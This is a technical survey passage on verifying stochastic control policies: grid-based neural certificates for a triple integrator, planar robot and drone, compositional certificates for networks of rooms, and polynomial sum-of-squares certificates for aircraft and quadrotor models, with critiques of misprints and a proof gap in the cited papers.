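The last column approximates the work in one full pass of the verifier. The drone's numbers would be even worse if its box were as wide as the robot's, because doubling the width multiplies the number of cells by 16.

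Badings and colleagues keep the starting grids manageable by making them coarser in higher dimensions and refining only where a check fails. Each refinement divides the mesh size by at most 10 in two dimensions, 4 in three and 2 in four, so a failed cell becomes at most 100, 64 or 16 smaller ones, respectively.

Often fewer are enough. Write $E$ for the value of $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp W(x')]$ from the cell's centre $\tilde x$. The verifier computes a suggested mesh

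$$\lambda = \max\left\{0.8 \cdot \frac{W(\tilde x) - E}{K},\ \frac{W_{LB}(\tilde x) - E}{K}\right\}$$

and does not refine beyond it in that round. The second term is the mesh at which the centre would just pass with the present lower bound $W_{LB}$. The first term allows for the fact that $W_{LB}$ moves closer to $W(\tilde x)$ as the cell shrinks, with the factor 0.8 as a reserve for harder points nearby.

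Suppose $K = 50$, $\tau = 0.04$, $W(\tilde x) - E = 1$ and $W_{LB}(\tilde x) - E = 0.6$. The required margin is 2, so the cell fails. The suggested mesh is 0.016, which means three cells per axis, or 27 in three dimensions instead of 64.

The saving depends on how many cells fail. If 5% of the triple integrator's starting cells need a mesh of 0.01, the verifier adds 1.35 million cells to the original 422,000, for a total of about 1.77 million. A uniform grid with that mesh has 27 million cells, about 15 times as many. But if the share of the volume that needs refining stays the same as the dimension $d$ increases, the number of small cells still grows exponentially with $d$.

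The learner can also make verification easier. Its loss penalizes any decrease too small to pass on a grid with a chosen mesh, called the loss mesh. A larger loss mesh makes the certificate harder to train but easier to check. Badings and colleagues start with a loss mesh of 0.001 on most two-dimensional systems, 0.005 on the three-dimensional ones and 0.01 on the drone, and lower it after each round of the loop.

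Refinement cannot be avoided where the system moves slowly. Write $K = c\,L_W$ with $c = L_{f,x} + L_{f,u} L_\pi$. In one step, $W$ cannot fall on average by more than $L_W$ times the average distance that the state moves. It has to fall by more than $\tau c\,L_W$ to pass the check, so

$$\tau \ <\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x' - \tilde x\|_1}{c}.$$

The certificate's steepness and the threshold cancel, leaving only the movement per step and the coefficient $c$. A loose bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant therefore forces smaller cells even if the certificate is perfectly trained.

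### The triple integrator

The triple integrator is the linear system with one more variable in the chain:

$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.045\,x_2 + 0.35\,u + 0.01\,\omega_1,$$

$$x_2' = x_2 + 0.045\,x_3 + 0.45\,u + 0.01\,\omega_2,$$

$$x_3' = 0.9\,x_3 + 0.5\,u + 0.005\,\omega_3.$$

The state space is $[-1, 1]^3$ and the action lies in $[-1, 1]$. The action shifts all three variables at once, whereas in a textbook triple integrator it enters only the last equation and affects the other two variables later, through the chain.

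The initial set is the union of $[0.2, 0.25]^2 \times [-0.1, 0.1]$ and $[-0.25, -0.2]^2 \times [-0.1, 0.1]$. The target set is $[-0.2, 0.2]^3$. The unsafe set consists of $[0.9, 1]^2 \times [0, 1]$ and its mirror image. The 1-norm distance between the initial and unsafe sets is 1.3.

The rule $u = -0.82\,x_1$ takes every initial state into the target in one step under every possible disturbance. The margin is small, since $x_1$ can end as high as 0.1995 and $x_3$ as low as $-0.1975$. The standard layout of the linear system also needs only one step, and the two benchmarks have similar equations and sets, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of dimension.

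### The planar robot

The robot has a position $(x_1, x_2)$ and a speed $x_3$, and chooses an acceleration $u_1$ and a heading $u_2$, both in $[-1, 1]$. If $s = x_3 + 0.4\,u_1$ is the new speed, then

$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.2\,s\cos(\pi u_2) + 0.01\,\omega_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + 0.2\,s\sin(\pi u_2) + 0.01\,\omega_2, \qquad x_3' = s.$$

The first two printed equations have $x_2$ instead of $x_3$. This must be a mistake, because as printed, the third variable would affect neither the position nor the specification.

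The state space is $[-1, 1]^3$. The robot starts in $[0.4, 0.6] \times [-0.8, -0.6]$, at the lower right, with a speed between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. It has to reach $[-1, -0.6] \times [0.6, 1]$, at the upper left, at any speed. Four rectangles are unsafe, also at any speed:

- a block in the middle, $[-0.4, 0] \times [-0.4, 0.1]$;
- a strip at the left edge, $[-1, -0.8] \times [-1, 0]$;
- a strip at the top, $[-0.1, 1] \times [0.8, 1]$;
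- a strip at the right edge, $[0.8, 1] \times [0, 0.8]$.

The straight line from the middle of the initial set to the middle of the target runs through the central block for a distance of almost 0.3. The robot's longest step is 0.2, so a robot on that line lands in the block at least once. The loss for the starting policy includes the distance to the target and a bonus for arriving, but no penalty for collisions, so the policy has to learn to go round the block during the learner-verifier loop.

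The robot's trip is also much longer than the triple integrator's. Without noise, a robot that starts at rest in the far corner of the initial set needs at least 11 steps, even if it ignores the obstacles.

### Runtimes in three dimensions

As before, the times are averages in seconds and a dash marks a failure.

| System | Verifier | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple integrator | logRASM, tighter bounds | 453 | 522 | 509 | 454 |
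| | logRASM | 1,215** | 1,130* | 1,225* | 1,197 |
| | RASM, tighter bounds | 1,208** | – | – | – |
| | baseline | – | – | – | – |
| Planar robot | logRASM, tighter bounds | 319 | 294 | 400* | – |
| | logRASM | – | – | – | – |
| | RASM, tighter bounds | – | – | – | – |
| | baseline | – | – | – | – |

(* One of the ten runs hit the limit. ** Two did.)

On the triple integrator, the best verifier takes 9 to 11 times as long as on the standard linear layout, and again the threshold makes little difference. The starting workload, measured as state cells times noise cells, is seven times as large, so most of the extra time is about what we would expect from the larger grid.

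Tighter Lipschitz bounds made almost no difference to logRASMs on the standard linear layout, but here they cut the time by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7. The difference in dimension could explain this. If a loose bound makes $K$ 1.5 times too large, the verifier needs 2.3 times as many cells in two dimensions, 3.4 times as many in three and 5.1 times as many in four. Tighter bounds therefore help more on larger systems, and testing them only on a two-dimensional benchmark can make them seem useless.

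On the triple integrator, RASMs with tighter bounds fail from 0.99 upwards, whereas on the standard linear layout they reached 0.9999. At 0.99, a RASM for the triple integrator needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 76, and under the rule $u = -0.82\,x_1$ the mesh on the initial states must be below about 0.006. Only 14,000 such cells cover those states, so the minimum steepness does not explain the failure. More likely, the trained networks are steeper than necessary, which increases the number of cells with the cube of the steepness. At 0.9999, even the minimum steepness would require 14 billion cells, which is certainly too many.

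### Why the robot is harder for weaker verifiers

The triple integrator and the planar robot both have three state variables, but neither is harder for every verifier. Three of the four verifiers fail on the robot at every threshold, including 0.8, while two of those three succeed on the triple integrator at 0.9. The best verifier is faster on the robot at thresholds below its limit, and passes there at 0.8 in 292 seconds. The robot has a third fewer noise cells, which accounts for much of the difference in speed.

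The robot's trigonometric terms hardly affect the margin. The constants are $L_{f,x} = 1.4$ and $L_{f,u} = 0.4\pi \approx 1.26$ for the robot, against 1.045 and 1.3 for the triple integrator. In both cases, training the starting policy penalizes Lipschitz bounds above 10. At a bound of exactly 10, the coefficient $c$ is about 14 for both systems.

The second action could affect verification indirectly, because in the 1-norm a policy's Lipschitz constant adds up the changes in both outputs. Collision avoidance also has two actions, and the tighter verifiers succeeded on it. But each unit of action there moves the state by at most 0.2, so a steep policy hinders verification less than it does on the robot.

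The obstacles and the length of the trip explain more. Over 11 steps, the robot's RASM can drop by at most 0.09 per step on average, while on the triple integrator the entire drop can happen in one step. With $c = 4$ for both systems and the smallest Lipschitz constant that each specification allows, a uniform grid would need about 570,000 cells for the triple integrator at 0.9 and almost 700 million for the robot at 0.8.

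A logRASM has no lower limit, so this argument does not cover the variant that uses logRASMs without tighter bounds. On the hard linear layout, loose bounds multiplied runtimes by 2.7 at a threshold of 0.8 and by 3.5 at 0.9. If finer cells caused all of that increase, the same looseness in three dimensions would multiply runtimes by about 4.5 and 6.7. The robot's runtimes would then be around 1,300 and 2,100 seconds, the first under the 1,800-second limit and the second over it.

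The hard layout differs from the standard one only in its sets, yet it produced much the same pattern: RASMs fail in every case, loose bounds require much more computation, and the full method still works at most thresholds. The robot's layout is therefore the most likely cause of its difficulty. Running the robot in an empty room would test this directly, but Badings and colleagues did not try it.

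### The drone

The four-dimensional system, Drone4D, is a drone moving in a plane. Its positions are $x_1$ and $x_3$, with velocities $x_2$ and $x_4$, and it chooses two accelerations in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The time step is 0.5, which gives

$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.125\,u_1,$$

$$x_2' = x_2 - 0.01\,x_2^3 + 0.5\,u_1 + 0.01\,\omega_1,$$

$$x_3' = x_3 + 0.5\,x_4 + 0.125\,u_2,$$

$$x_4' = x_4 - 0.005\,x_4^3 + 0.5\,u_2 - 0.05\sin(\pi x_1) + 0.01\,\omega_2.$$

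The state space is $[-0.5, 0.5]^4$. The positions $x_1$ and $x_3$ both start in $[-0.45, -0.35]$, and the velocities $x_2$ and $x_4$ start in $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and $[0.25, 0.35]$. If we picture $x_1$ as horizontal and $x_3$ as vertical, the drone starts at the lower left, already climbing, and has to reach the upper right corner, where both positions lie in $[0.3, 0.5]$. The target and unsafe sets do not depend on the velocities.

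Two unsafe blocks form a staircase at the lower right. One covers $x_1 \in [0, 0.2]$ up to $x_3 = 0.1$, and the other covers $x_1 \in [0.2, 0.5]$ up to $x_3 = 0.3$. A third block covers the left half, $x_1 \in [-0.5, 0]$, and the paper prints its $x_3$ range as $[0.4, 0.3]$.

Badings and colleagues call their drone results preliminary. Their method verified thresholds up to 0.9999 within 90 minutes for only 5 of the 10 seeds, using networks with two hidden layers instead of three. The drone would count as a failure under the rule they apply to the other benchmarks.

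The drone can cover the horizontal distance in five steps even from the worst initial state, so the length of the trip doesn't explain the difficulty. But the certificate must be steep, because the initial states are only 0.35 from the staircase. At 0.9999, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 26, compared with 7 for the triple integrator and 15 for the robot. In four dimensions, doubling the steepness can multiply the number of cells by 16.

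### How the drone's two axes are coupled

In the dynamics, the two axes interact only through the sine term, which lets $x_1$ affect $x_4$. Nothing vertical affects the horizontal motion. The term changes the vertical velocity by at most 0.05 per step, which an action of 0.1 cancels. It also does not increase the computation needed for the check. It raises the Lipschitz coefficient for $x_1$ from 1 to 1.16, but the velocities already force $L_{f,x} = 1.5$, so the margin would be the same without the term.

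The unsafe set couples the axes much more strongly. Suppose the drone starts at $x_1 = -0.35$ and $x_3 = -0.45$, with velocities $x_2 = 0.1$ and $x_4 = 0.25$, and accelerates as fast as possible on each axis without exceeding the velocity limit of 0.5. After three steps, it is at about $(0.22, 0.22)$, which is inside the taller block. The horizontal controller therefore has to move the drone more slowly until it has gained enough height.

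This coupling also rules out a tempting shortcut. With a certificate of the form $V_1(x_1, x_2) + V_2(x_3, x_4)$, a verifier could work with functions of two variables each. No such certificate exists for the drone, at any threshold above zero:

1. At the starting height, moving right to the target's horizontal range puts the drone inside the unsafe block. The certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ in the block, so $V_1$ must be larger on the right than on the left.
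2. In a sum, moving right increases the certificate by the same amount at every height.
3. Now place the drone at its initial horizontal position and velocity, with the vertical state that makes $V_2$ smallest. The certificate is at most 1 there, so the expected-decrease condition applies. But every state in the target has a higher value, because $V_1$ is larger and $V_2$ cannot be smaller. The drone would have to reach the target, or the level $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$, while the certificate decreased on average, which is impossible.

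The same argument works for a logRASM that is a sum. It uses neither the sine term nor the misprinted block, so it would hold even if the dynamics did not couple the two axes. Four variables are unavoidable because of what the specification forbids, which cannot be seen by counting the coupling terms in the equations.

### Errors to fix before reusing the drone

The interval $[0.4, 0.3]$ contains no numbers if one reads it literally, and the possible corrections lead to different tasks:

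- **No block at all.** The drone can climb to its final height first and then fly right.
- **$[0.3, 0.4]$, with the ends swapped.** The block is a strip 0.1 thick. At a vertical velocity of 0.3 the drone rises 0.15 per step, so it can be below the strip at one time step and above it at the next without ever counting as unsafe.
- **$[0.4, 0.5]$.** A free lane between heights 0.3 and 0.4 leads straight into the target.
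- **$[0.3, 0.5]$.** The drone has to stay below 0.3 until it has passed $x_1 = 0$, and then be above 0.3 before it reaches $x_1 = 0.2$.

Only the last version requires the drone to coordinate its climb with its horizontal position throughout the trip. In the others, a slow horizontal controller and a separate vertical one that cancels the sine term could be enough, although the certificate would still need all four variables.

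Two other details look wrong. The paper gives $L_{f,u} = 0.5$, but one unit of action changes the position by 0.125 and the velocity by 0.5, which adds up to 0.625. If the verifier used the smaller value, its margin was up to 20% too small, and a function that passed the check might not be a valid certificate. The printed training loss also measures the distance to $(-0.4, -0.4)$, the middle of the initial set, though the text describes it as the distance to the target.

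Anyone reusing the drone should therefore compare these details with the code and with the version Badings and colleagues published at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2025. The repository's address is on the page for *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'*.

### Beyond four dimensions

On a single machine with one graphics card, the practical limit for this method is about four state variables. With four, half the seeds fail even though the box is small, the mesh starts at 0.06 and only two of the variables have noise of their own. With the same width and starting mesh, a fifth variable would raise the starting grid from 1.3 million cells to about 130 million, and a sixth would raise it to 16 billion. A machine 100 times as fast could handle only roughly one more variable.

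## Room-temperature networks and the effect of coupling

Grid checks work only up to about four state variables, yet several papers certify buildings with 1,000 rooms, each with its own temperature. They do this by certifying each room separately and then showing that neighbouring rooms influence each other too weakly to invalidate the result.

### The model

Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates*, arrange the rooms in a ring, so that each has two neighbours. With their constants filled in, the temperature of room $i$ in degrees Celsius follows

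$$T_i' = T_i + 0.005\,(T_{i-1} + T_{i+1} - 2T_i) + 0.06\,(-15 - T_i) + 0.145\,u_i\,(45 - T_i) + 0.1\,\omega_i .$$

The terms after $T_i$ are the heat exchange with the adjacent rooms, the loss to outside air at −15 °C, the heat from a heater at 45 °C, and the noise. The rooms start between 19.5 and 20 °C and must stay between 17 and 23 °C for ten time steps. The controller, $u_i = 0.8 - 0.012\,T_i$, uses only the temperature of its own room and is not a neural network.

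This is an easy control problem. Under the rule, the rooms settle near 19.6 degrees, and each step removes almost a fifth of any deviation. If the noise is standard normal, a room typically fluctuates by 0.17 degrees, while the nearest limit is 2.6 degrees away. Feedback isn't necessary, since a heater fixed at $u_i = 0.565$ also holds the rooms near 19.6 degrees. This works because a warmer room loses more heat and gains less.

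*PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024), which presents a software tool that searches for polynomial certificates, uses a single room with nearly the same constants and a linear controller. The paper gives the coefficient of the outside air as 0.6, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.06, because the room would otherwise cool from 19.75 degrees to about 1 degree in one step. Its three-room model is easier still because it has no heater. The outside air is at 10 degrees, the rooms start at 17 to 18, and a state is unsafe only if all three rooms are between 29 and 30, so the rooms cool down, away from the unsafe set.

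### Why the number of rooms can be so large

A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients when it depends on one temperature and about 42 billion when it depends on 1,000. Searching for one certificate per room avoids this growth. Since the rooms are identical, a single search is enough, and it took Anand and colleagues about ten seconds.

*Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) covers an infinite network of rooms and takes about 0.05 seconds per room. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) certifies three rooms jointly and takes 497 seconds. The number of rooms is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which depends on how a method extends its analysis from one room to the whole building.

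### From one room to the building

Anand and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They treat the temperatures of the two neighbours as unknown inputs. Let $w$ be the larger of the two.
2. They use an SOS program to find a certificate that depends on one room's temperature, $B_i(T_i) = 0.7659\,T_i^2 - 30.24\,T_i + 298.5$, which is roughly $0.77\,(T_i - 19.74)^2$. It is at most 0.13 at the initial temperatures and at least 4.4 at the unsafe ones. Whatever the neighbours do, it has to satisfy

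$$\mathbb{E}[B_i(T_i')] \ \le\ \max\big\{0.99\,B_i(T_i),\ \ 4.99 \cdot 10^{-5}\,w^2,\ \ 0.0139\big\}.$$

3. They express the neighbour's influence in terms of the neighbour's own certificate. Since $B_j(T_j) \ge 5 \cdot 10^{-5}\,T_j^2$, the middle term is at most $0.998\,B_j(T_j)$.
4. They check that the interaction is weak enough, which control theorists call a small-gain condition. Here it holds because both factors, 0.99 and 0.998, are below 1. In general, single factors may exceed 1 as long as the product around every closed loop of influences stays below 1.
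5. They take the largest local certificate, $B = \max_i B_i$, as the certificate of the building. If any room is too hot or too cold, $B$ is at least 4.4. The probability of failure within $H$ steps is then at most

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{0.13}{4.4}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{0.0139}{4.4}\Big)^{H} .$$

The paper gives a failure bound of 0.054 and rounds the resulting guarantee to 0.95. Over 100 steps, the same formula guarantees only 0.71.

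Other papers replace step 4. *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems* (2021) calls the loop condition hard to check in large networks and instead finds suitable local certificates and controllers by optimization. *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Interconnected Stochastic Systems with Markovian Switching* (2022) uses a condition that accounts for how the subsystems are connected and can hold regardless of how many there are.

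### A gap in the proof

The formula in step 5 does not contain the number of rooms. This is suspicious, because more rooms mean more chances for one to leave the safe range. The proof has a gap. Step 5 requires a bound on the expected value of the largest certificate, but steps 2 to 4 bound only the largest of the expected values. By Jensen's inequality, the first is never smaller than the second, and the proof uses the inequality in the wrong direction.

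With 1,000 rooms, standard normal noise adds about 0.008 to the expected certificate of each room but about 0.09 to the expected largest certificate. The largest certificate rises more because in almost every step some room receives a disturbance of more than three standard deviations. Replacing 0.0139 with 0.09 in the formula lowers the ten-step guarantee to about 0.8.

The building is nevertheless safe, and a cruder argument proves it:

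1. Ten steps in 1,000 rooms involve 10,000 disturbances. Suppose that none exceeds five standard deviations, or 0.5 degrees.
2. As long as every room is in the safe range, the neighbours push a room away from its resting point of 19.62 by at most 0.034 degrees per step.
3. Each step therefore shrinks a room's deviation to at most 81% and then adds at most 0.534. Starting from at most 0.38, the deviation after ten steps is at most

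$$0.81^{10} \cdot 0.38 + 0.534 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.81^{10}}{0.19} \ \approx\ 2.52 ,$$

which is less than the 2.62 degrees to the nearest limit.

4. A normal disturbance exceeds five standard deviations with probability $5.7 \cdot 10^{-7}$, so at least one of the 10,000 does so with probability at most 0.0057.

All 1,000 rooms therefore stay safe with probability at least 0.994. This argument also certifies each room under an assumption about its neighbours, but it applies the probability bound to the disturbances, whose 10,000 tiny risks add up to a small total.

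### Adding certificates instead

*Compositional Design of Safety Controllers for Large-Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Zaker, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2024) adds the local certificates instead of taking the largest. This is sound because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The method is tested on a ring of 1,000 nonlinear subsystems, each with one state variable that moves continuously but also jumps. The controllers are again polynomials.

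In their first example, each subsystem satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[B_i(x_i')] \ \le\ 0.99\,B_i(x_i) + 10^{-5}\,x_{i-1}^2 + 0.0012, \qquad B_i(x_i) \ge 0.0011\,x_i^2 .$$

The neighbour's term is therefore at most $0.009\,B_{i-1}$. In the sum over all subsystems, each certificate has a coefficient of about $0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999$, which is still below 1.

The specification is weak because the unsafe set, $[9,10]^{1000}$, requires all 1,000 subsystems to be between 9 and 10 at the same time. If only 999 are in that range, the network counts as safe. A bound on the probability that a single subsystem enters the range would therefore imply the same guarantee.

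Summing the local certificates can't easily do better. If one unsafe subsystem is to count as a failure, the sum's unsafe level can be at most about 7.2, the unsafe level of a single certificate. But each certificate can start as high as 0.0675, so the sum over 1,000 subsystems can start at 67.5, well above that level.

| Network | Size | Certified bound | Steps | Time | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
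| Rooms in a ring (Anand and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.946 | 10 | 10 s per room | any room out of range |
| Oscillators, all connected (Anand and colleagues) | 100 | 0.943 and 0.891 | 7 | 60 s and 20 s | any oscillator out of range |
| Jumping subsystems in a ring (Zaker and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.974, 0.892 and 0.847 | 100 | 5 s per subsystem | all subsystems unsafe at once |
| Rooms, certified jointly (*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*) | 3 | 0.95 | 50 | 497 s | any room out of range |

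The results in the first two rows rely on the faulty proof step. *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (2020) also reaches 1,000 dimensions, with 500 subsystems of two variables each.

A guarantee can also be weak because it covers only the mean. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) controls a ten-room building so that the mean temperatures stay between 18 and 21.8 degrees. A room that is at 10 degrees half the time and at 30 the other half would meet this requirement, since its mean is 20.

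### A hundred rooms at 99 percent

Suppose that 100 identical rooms each stay safe with probability 0.99. If they don't interact and their noise is independent, all of them stay safe with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Without independence, the general tool is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. The sum here is $100 \cdot 0.01 = 1$, so the bound only shows that the probability of all rooms staying safe is at least 0. Verifying all 100 rooms takes no more work than verifying one, but the guarantee for the building is weak or empty.

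The union bound becomes useful when each room is much safer. If each room is safe with probability 0.9999, the bound guarantees that all 100 are safe with probability at least 0.99, and assuming independence would barely improve this. Larger networks therefore need very high thresholds for each room. To guarantee 0.95 for 1,000 rooms, each room needs 0.99995. A RASM for one room would then have to reach 20,000 on the unsafe states, while a logRASM would have to reach only 9.9.

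### Four kinds of coupling

In the ring of rooms, a neighbour one degree warmer raises a room's next temperature by 0.005 degrees. Even strong thermal coupling does little harm, because heat flows from warm rooms to cool ones, evening out their temperatures. In the three jointly certified rooms, the coupling coefficient is 90 times as large, at 0.45, yet the bound is still 0.95 over 50 steps. Networks in which neighbours can amplify a disturbance would be a harder test. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) includes strongly coupled microgrids, which are small local power networks, and trains neural certificates for the subsystems instead of one for the whole network.

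**Noise.** A cold spell can affect every room at once. If such shared disturbances make the rooms in the example above always fail at the same time, all 100 rooms stay safe with probability 0.99 instead of 0.37. If no two rooms ever fail together, that probability is 0. The safety probabilities of the individual rooms therefore don't determine the probability that all of them stay safe.

A neural policy that reads every temperature can couple rooms that barely affect each other physically. One unit of heating changes a room's temperature by about 3.7 degrees. If the policy changes the heater in room 1 by 0.0014 units for each degree of change in room 500, then room 500 affects room 1 as much as an adjacent room does. At 0.01 units per degree, it has seven times as much influence. In an ordinary fully connected network, every input feeds every neuron of the first layer, and training does not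 specifically push these distant influences to exactly zero. The ring then becomes a network in which each room has 999 neighbours, and the small-gain condition has to cover them all.

Designers can prevent this by restricting what each controller reads. In *On Incremental Design of Large-Scale Networks of Nondeterministic Metric Finite State Systems* (2026), each controller reads only the temperatures of its room and the two adjacent rooms, so the policy adds no new connections. Work on neural controllers for such networks is recent. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) found no earlier certified neural controllers with cooperative guarantees of safety and stability for large networks.

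A specification that requires every room to stay within its temperature range couples the rooms even if they never exchange heat. Similarly, the drone's obstacles coupled two axes that were barely coupled in the dynamics.

### Coupling that comes from the coordinates

Interval methods store a separate range for each variable and discard any relation between variables. They lose precision whenever a calculation mixes variables, even if the mixing later cancels out.

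Rotating the square $[-1,1]^2$ by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the square. Rotating the diamond back would give the original square, but an interval method rotates the box instead, so its final box is twice as wide as the original. With 64 variables and a rotation that mixes them all equally, so that every matrix entry is $\pm\frac18$, each rotation widens the box by a factor of 8. Two network layers that cancel exactly then appear to widen the box by a factor of 64. Multiplying the norms of the layers also gives 64 as a bound on a Lipschitz constant that is really 1.

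One useful test is to take a building whose rooms don't interact and describe it, along with its safe and unsafe sets, in rotated coordinates. The true probability of success stays the same, so any loss in the certified bound comes from the method.

### Experiments that vary the coupling

None of these studies varies the coupling strength while keeping everything else fixed. Zaker and colleagues come closest by repeating their experiment on a denser network, in which each subsystem depends on three others instead of one, with all other parameters the same.

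They remark that denser connections make the combination condition harder to satisfy. The ring's certificate would fail on the denser network, since three neighbours raise its factor to $0.99 + 3 \cdot 0.009 \approx 1.02$. But the SOS program finds a different certificate there, with a lower bound of $0.009\,x_i^2$ instead of $0.0011\,x_i^2$, so each neighbour adds only about 0.001 to the factor. The condition then holds by a wider margin than on the ring. The published constants give a guarantee of about 0.968 for the denser network, compared with 0.974 for the ring.

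Tripling the number of connections therefore lowered the result by less than one percentage point. This does not show how the method performs under strong coupling, because the description of the ring gives no values for the two coupling coefficients.

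## Aircraft and quadrotor models with polynomial certificates

Researchers could handle the thousand-room buildings because they certified one room at a time. Algebraic methods also avoid the limits of a grid, but without splitting up the system. If the dynamics and the certificate are polynomials, a single optimization can find the certificate and prove that its conditions hold for all states.

Three 2026 papers by Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian develop this approach. In March, *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* introduced a separate certificate for each time step. In April, *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* did the same for safety. In November, *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* reduced the method's computation enough to handle eight state variables. Each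 controller is either given in advance or a polynomial that the optimizer finds, and none is a neural network.

### The size of a sum-of-squares program

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so writing $x^2 - 2x + 2$ as $(x-1)^2 + 1$ proves that it is positive everywhere. To search for such a form, let $z(x)$ list all monomials of degree at most $d/2$. A polynomial $p$ of degree $d$ is a sum of squares exactly when

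$$p(x) = z(x)^{\top} Q\, z(x)$$

for some symmetric matrix $Q$ without negative eigenvalues. Matching coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of $Q$, so the search is a convex problem. To prove $p \ge 0$ only where $h \ge 0$, the solver looks for sums of squares $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ with $p = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 h$.

Polynomial dynamics keep the step condition polynomial. For example, if $x' = ax + \omega$ and the noise $\omega$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[(x')^2] = a^2x^2 + \sigma^2$, which is again a polynomial, so the solver does not need to divide the noise into cells.

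For $n$ state variables and degree $d$, Mazouz and colleagues put the size of each matrix block at $b = \binom{n+d}{d}$, the number of monomials, and the cost at $b^3$. At degree 8 this gives:

| State variables | $b$ | $b^3$ | Side of the smallest possible $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 91,000 | 15 |
| 3 | 165 | 4.5 million | 35 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 27 billion | 210 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 2.1 trillion | 495 |

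The last column is smaller because $Q$ needs monomials of only half the degree. At a fixed degree, $b$ grows like a power of $n$, while the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially. An eight-dimensional box of width 1 would need about 390 trillion cells at the drone's starting mesh. However, degree 8 is not guaranteed to be enough.

### Why one certificate for all steps is loose

These reach-avoid certificates are high where success is likely, unlike a RASM, which is low there. The time-invariant version uses one function $R$ for all steps. It requires $R \ge \gamma$ on initial states, $R \le 1 + \alpha$ on the target, $R \le \alpha$ on unsafe states, and $R(x) \le \mathbb{E}[R(x')] + \beta$ elsewhere. The claimed lower bound on the probability of success within $H$ steps is $\gamma - \alpha - H\beta$.

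The allowance $\beta$ has to cover the worst state, and the bound loosens by $\beta$ at every step. If a polynomial fits badly in one corner of the state space and needs $\beta = 0.05$ there, ten steps loosen the bound by 0.5, even if the system never visits that corner. $R$ also does not vary with the time left, although the chance of success does. A system five steps from its target cannot succeed with four steps left but may be almost certain to succeed with ten.

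The time-varying version uses functions $R_0, \dots, R_H$, where $R_i$ approximates from below the probability $V_i$ of success within $i$ steps. The conditions on target and unsafe states hold for every $i$, with slack $\alpha_i$, and $R_H \ge \gamma$ on initial states. In addition, $R_0 \le \alpha_0$ outside the target, and for safe states outside it

$$R_i(x) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[R_{i-1}(x')] - \alpha_{i-1} + \alpha_i + \beta_i .$$

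The proof shows by induction that $V_i \ge R_i - \alpha_i - (\beta_1 + \dots + \beta_i)$. With no steps left, the system succeeds only if it is already in the target, and the claim follows from the conditions on $R_0$. With $i$ steps left, $V_i(x) = \mathbb{E}[V_{i-1}(x')]$, and the claim follows from the step condition. The certified bound is $\gamma - \alpha_H - (\beta_1 + \dots + \beta_H)$.

The April paper's unstable two-dimensional system shows how much this can matter. Each coordinate follows $x' = 1.05x + \omega$, starts within 0.05 of zero and has to stay in $[-1, 0.5]$. For ten steps, Mazouz and colleagues proved 0.45 with one certificate of degree 24 in 177 seconds, and 0.94 with a certificate of degree 4 per step in 0.39 seconds. The paper gives the noise as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.01)$. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the true probability is practically 1, and the entire shortfall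 comes from the certificate. (If it is the variance, the system leaves the safe set more than a quarter of the time, and 0.94 is impossible.)

### Solving the steps in sequence

The March method finds all $H+1$ certificates in one program, with worst-case computation proportional to $(H+1)^3 b^3$. Each $R_i$ depends on the others only through $R_{i-1}$, so the November method solves for $R_0$ and $R_1$, fixes them, solves for $R_2$, and so on. This reduces the worst-case computation to $(H+1)\,b^3$, which is 441 times less at $H = 20$, and the solver has to hold only one small program in memory at a time.

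The initial states enter only at the last step, so if the earlier programs just minimize the slack, $R_i = 0$ everywhere is optimal but proves nothing. Mazouz and colleagues therefore reward high values at sample points. Uniform sampling spreads these points over the safe set. Initial-set tracking simulates the system and uses the states it visits, which requires a known controller and so cannot be used for synthesis. The samples affect only which certificate the solver returns, so a poor choice weakens the bound but does not invalidate it.

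On the aircraft, tripling the horizon from 10 to 30 raised the sequential time at degree 8 from 11 to 34 seconds, as the formula predicts. The one-shot time at degree 6 rose from 59 to 395 seconds, a factor of 6.7, compared with a worst case of 22. In March, Mazouz and colleagues had reported 1,124 seconds for the same horizon and degree, with a bound of 0.99, compared with 0.846 in November. The November paper does not explain the difference.

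### The aircraft

The aircraft's state consists of forward velocity $u$, vertical velocity $w$ and pitch rate $q$, each measured as a deviation from steady flight. With the March paper's constants and its time step of 0.1 seconds, the dynamics before control and noise are

$$u' = 0.984\,u + 0.147\,w - 0.516\,q,$$

$$w' = -0.141\,u + 0.595\,w + 0.588\,q,$$

$$q' = -0.010\,u - 0.320\,w - 1.000\,q .$$

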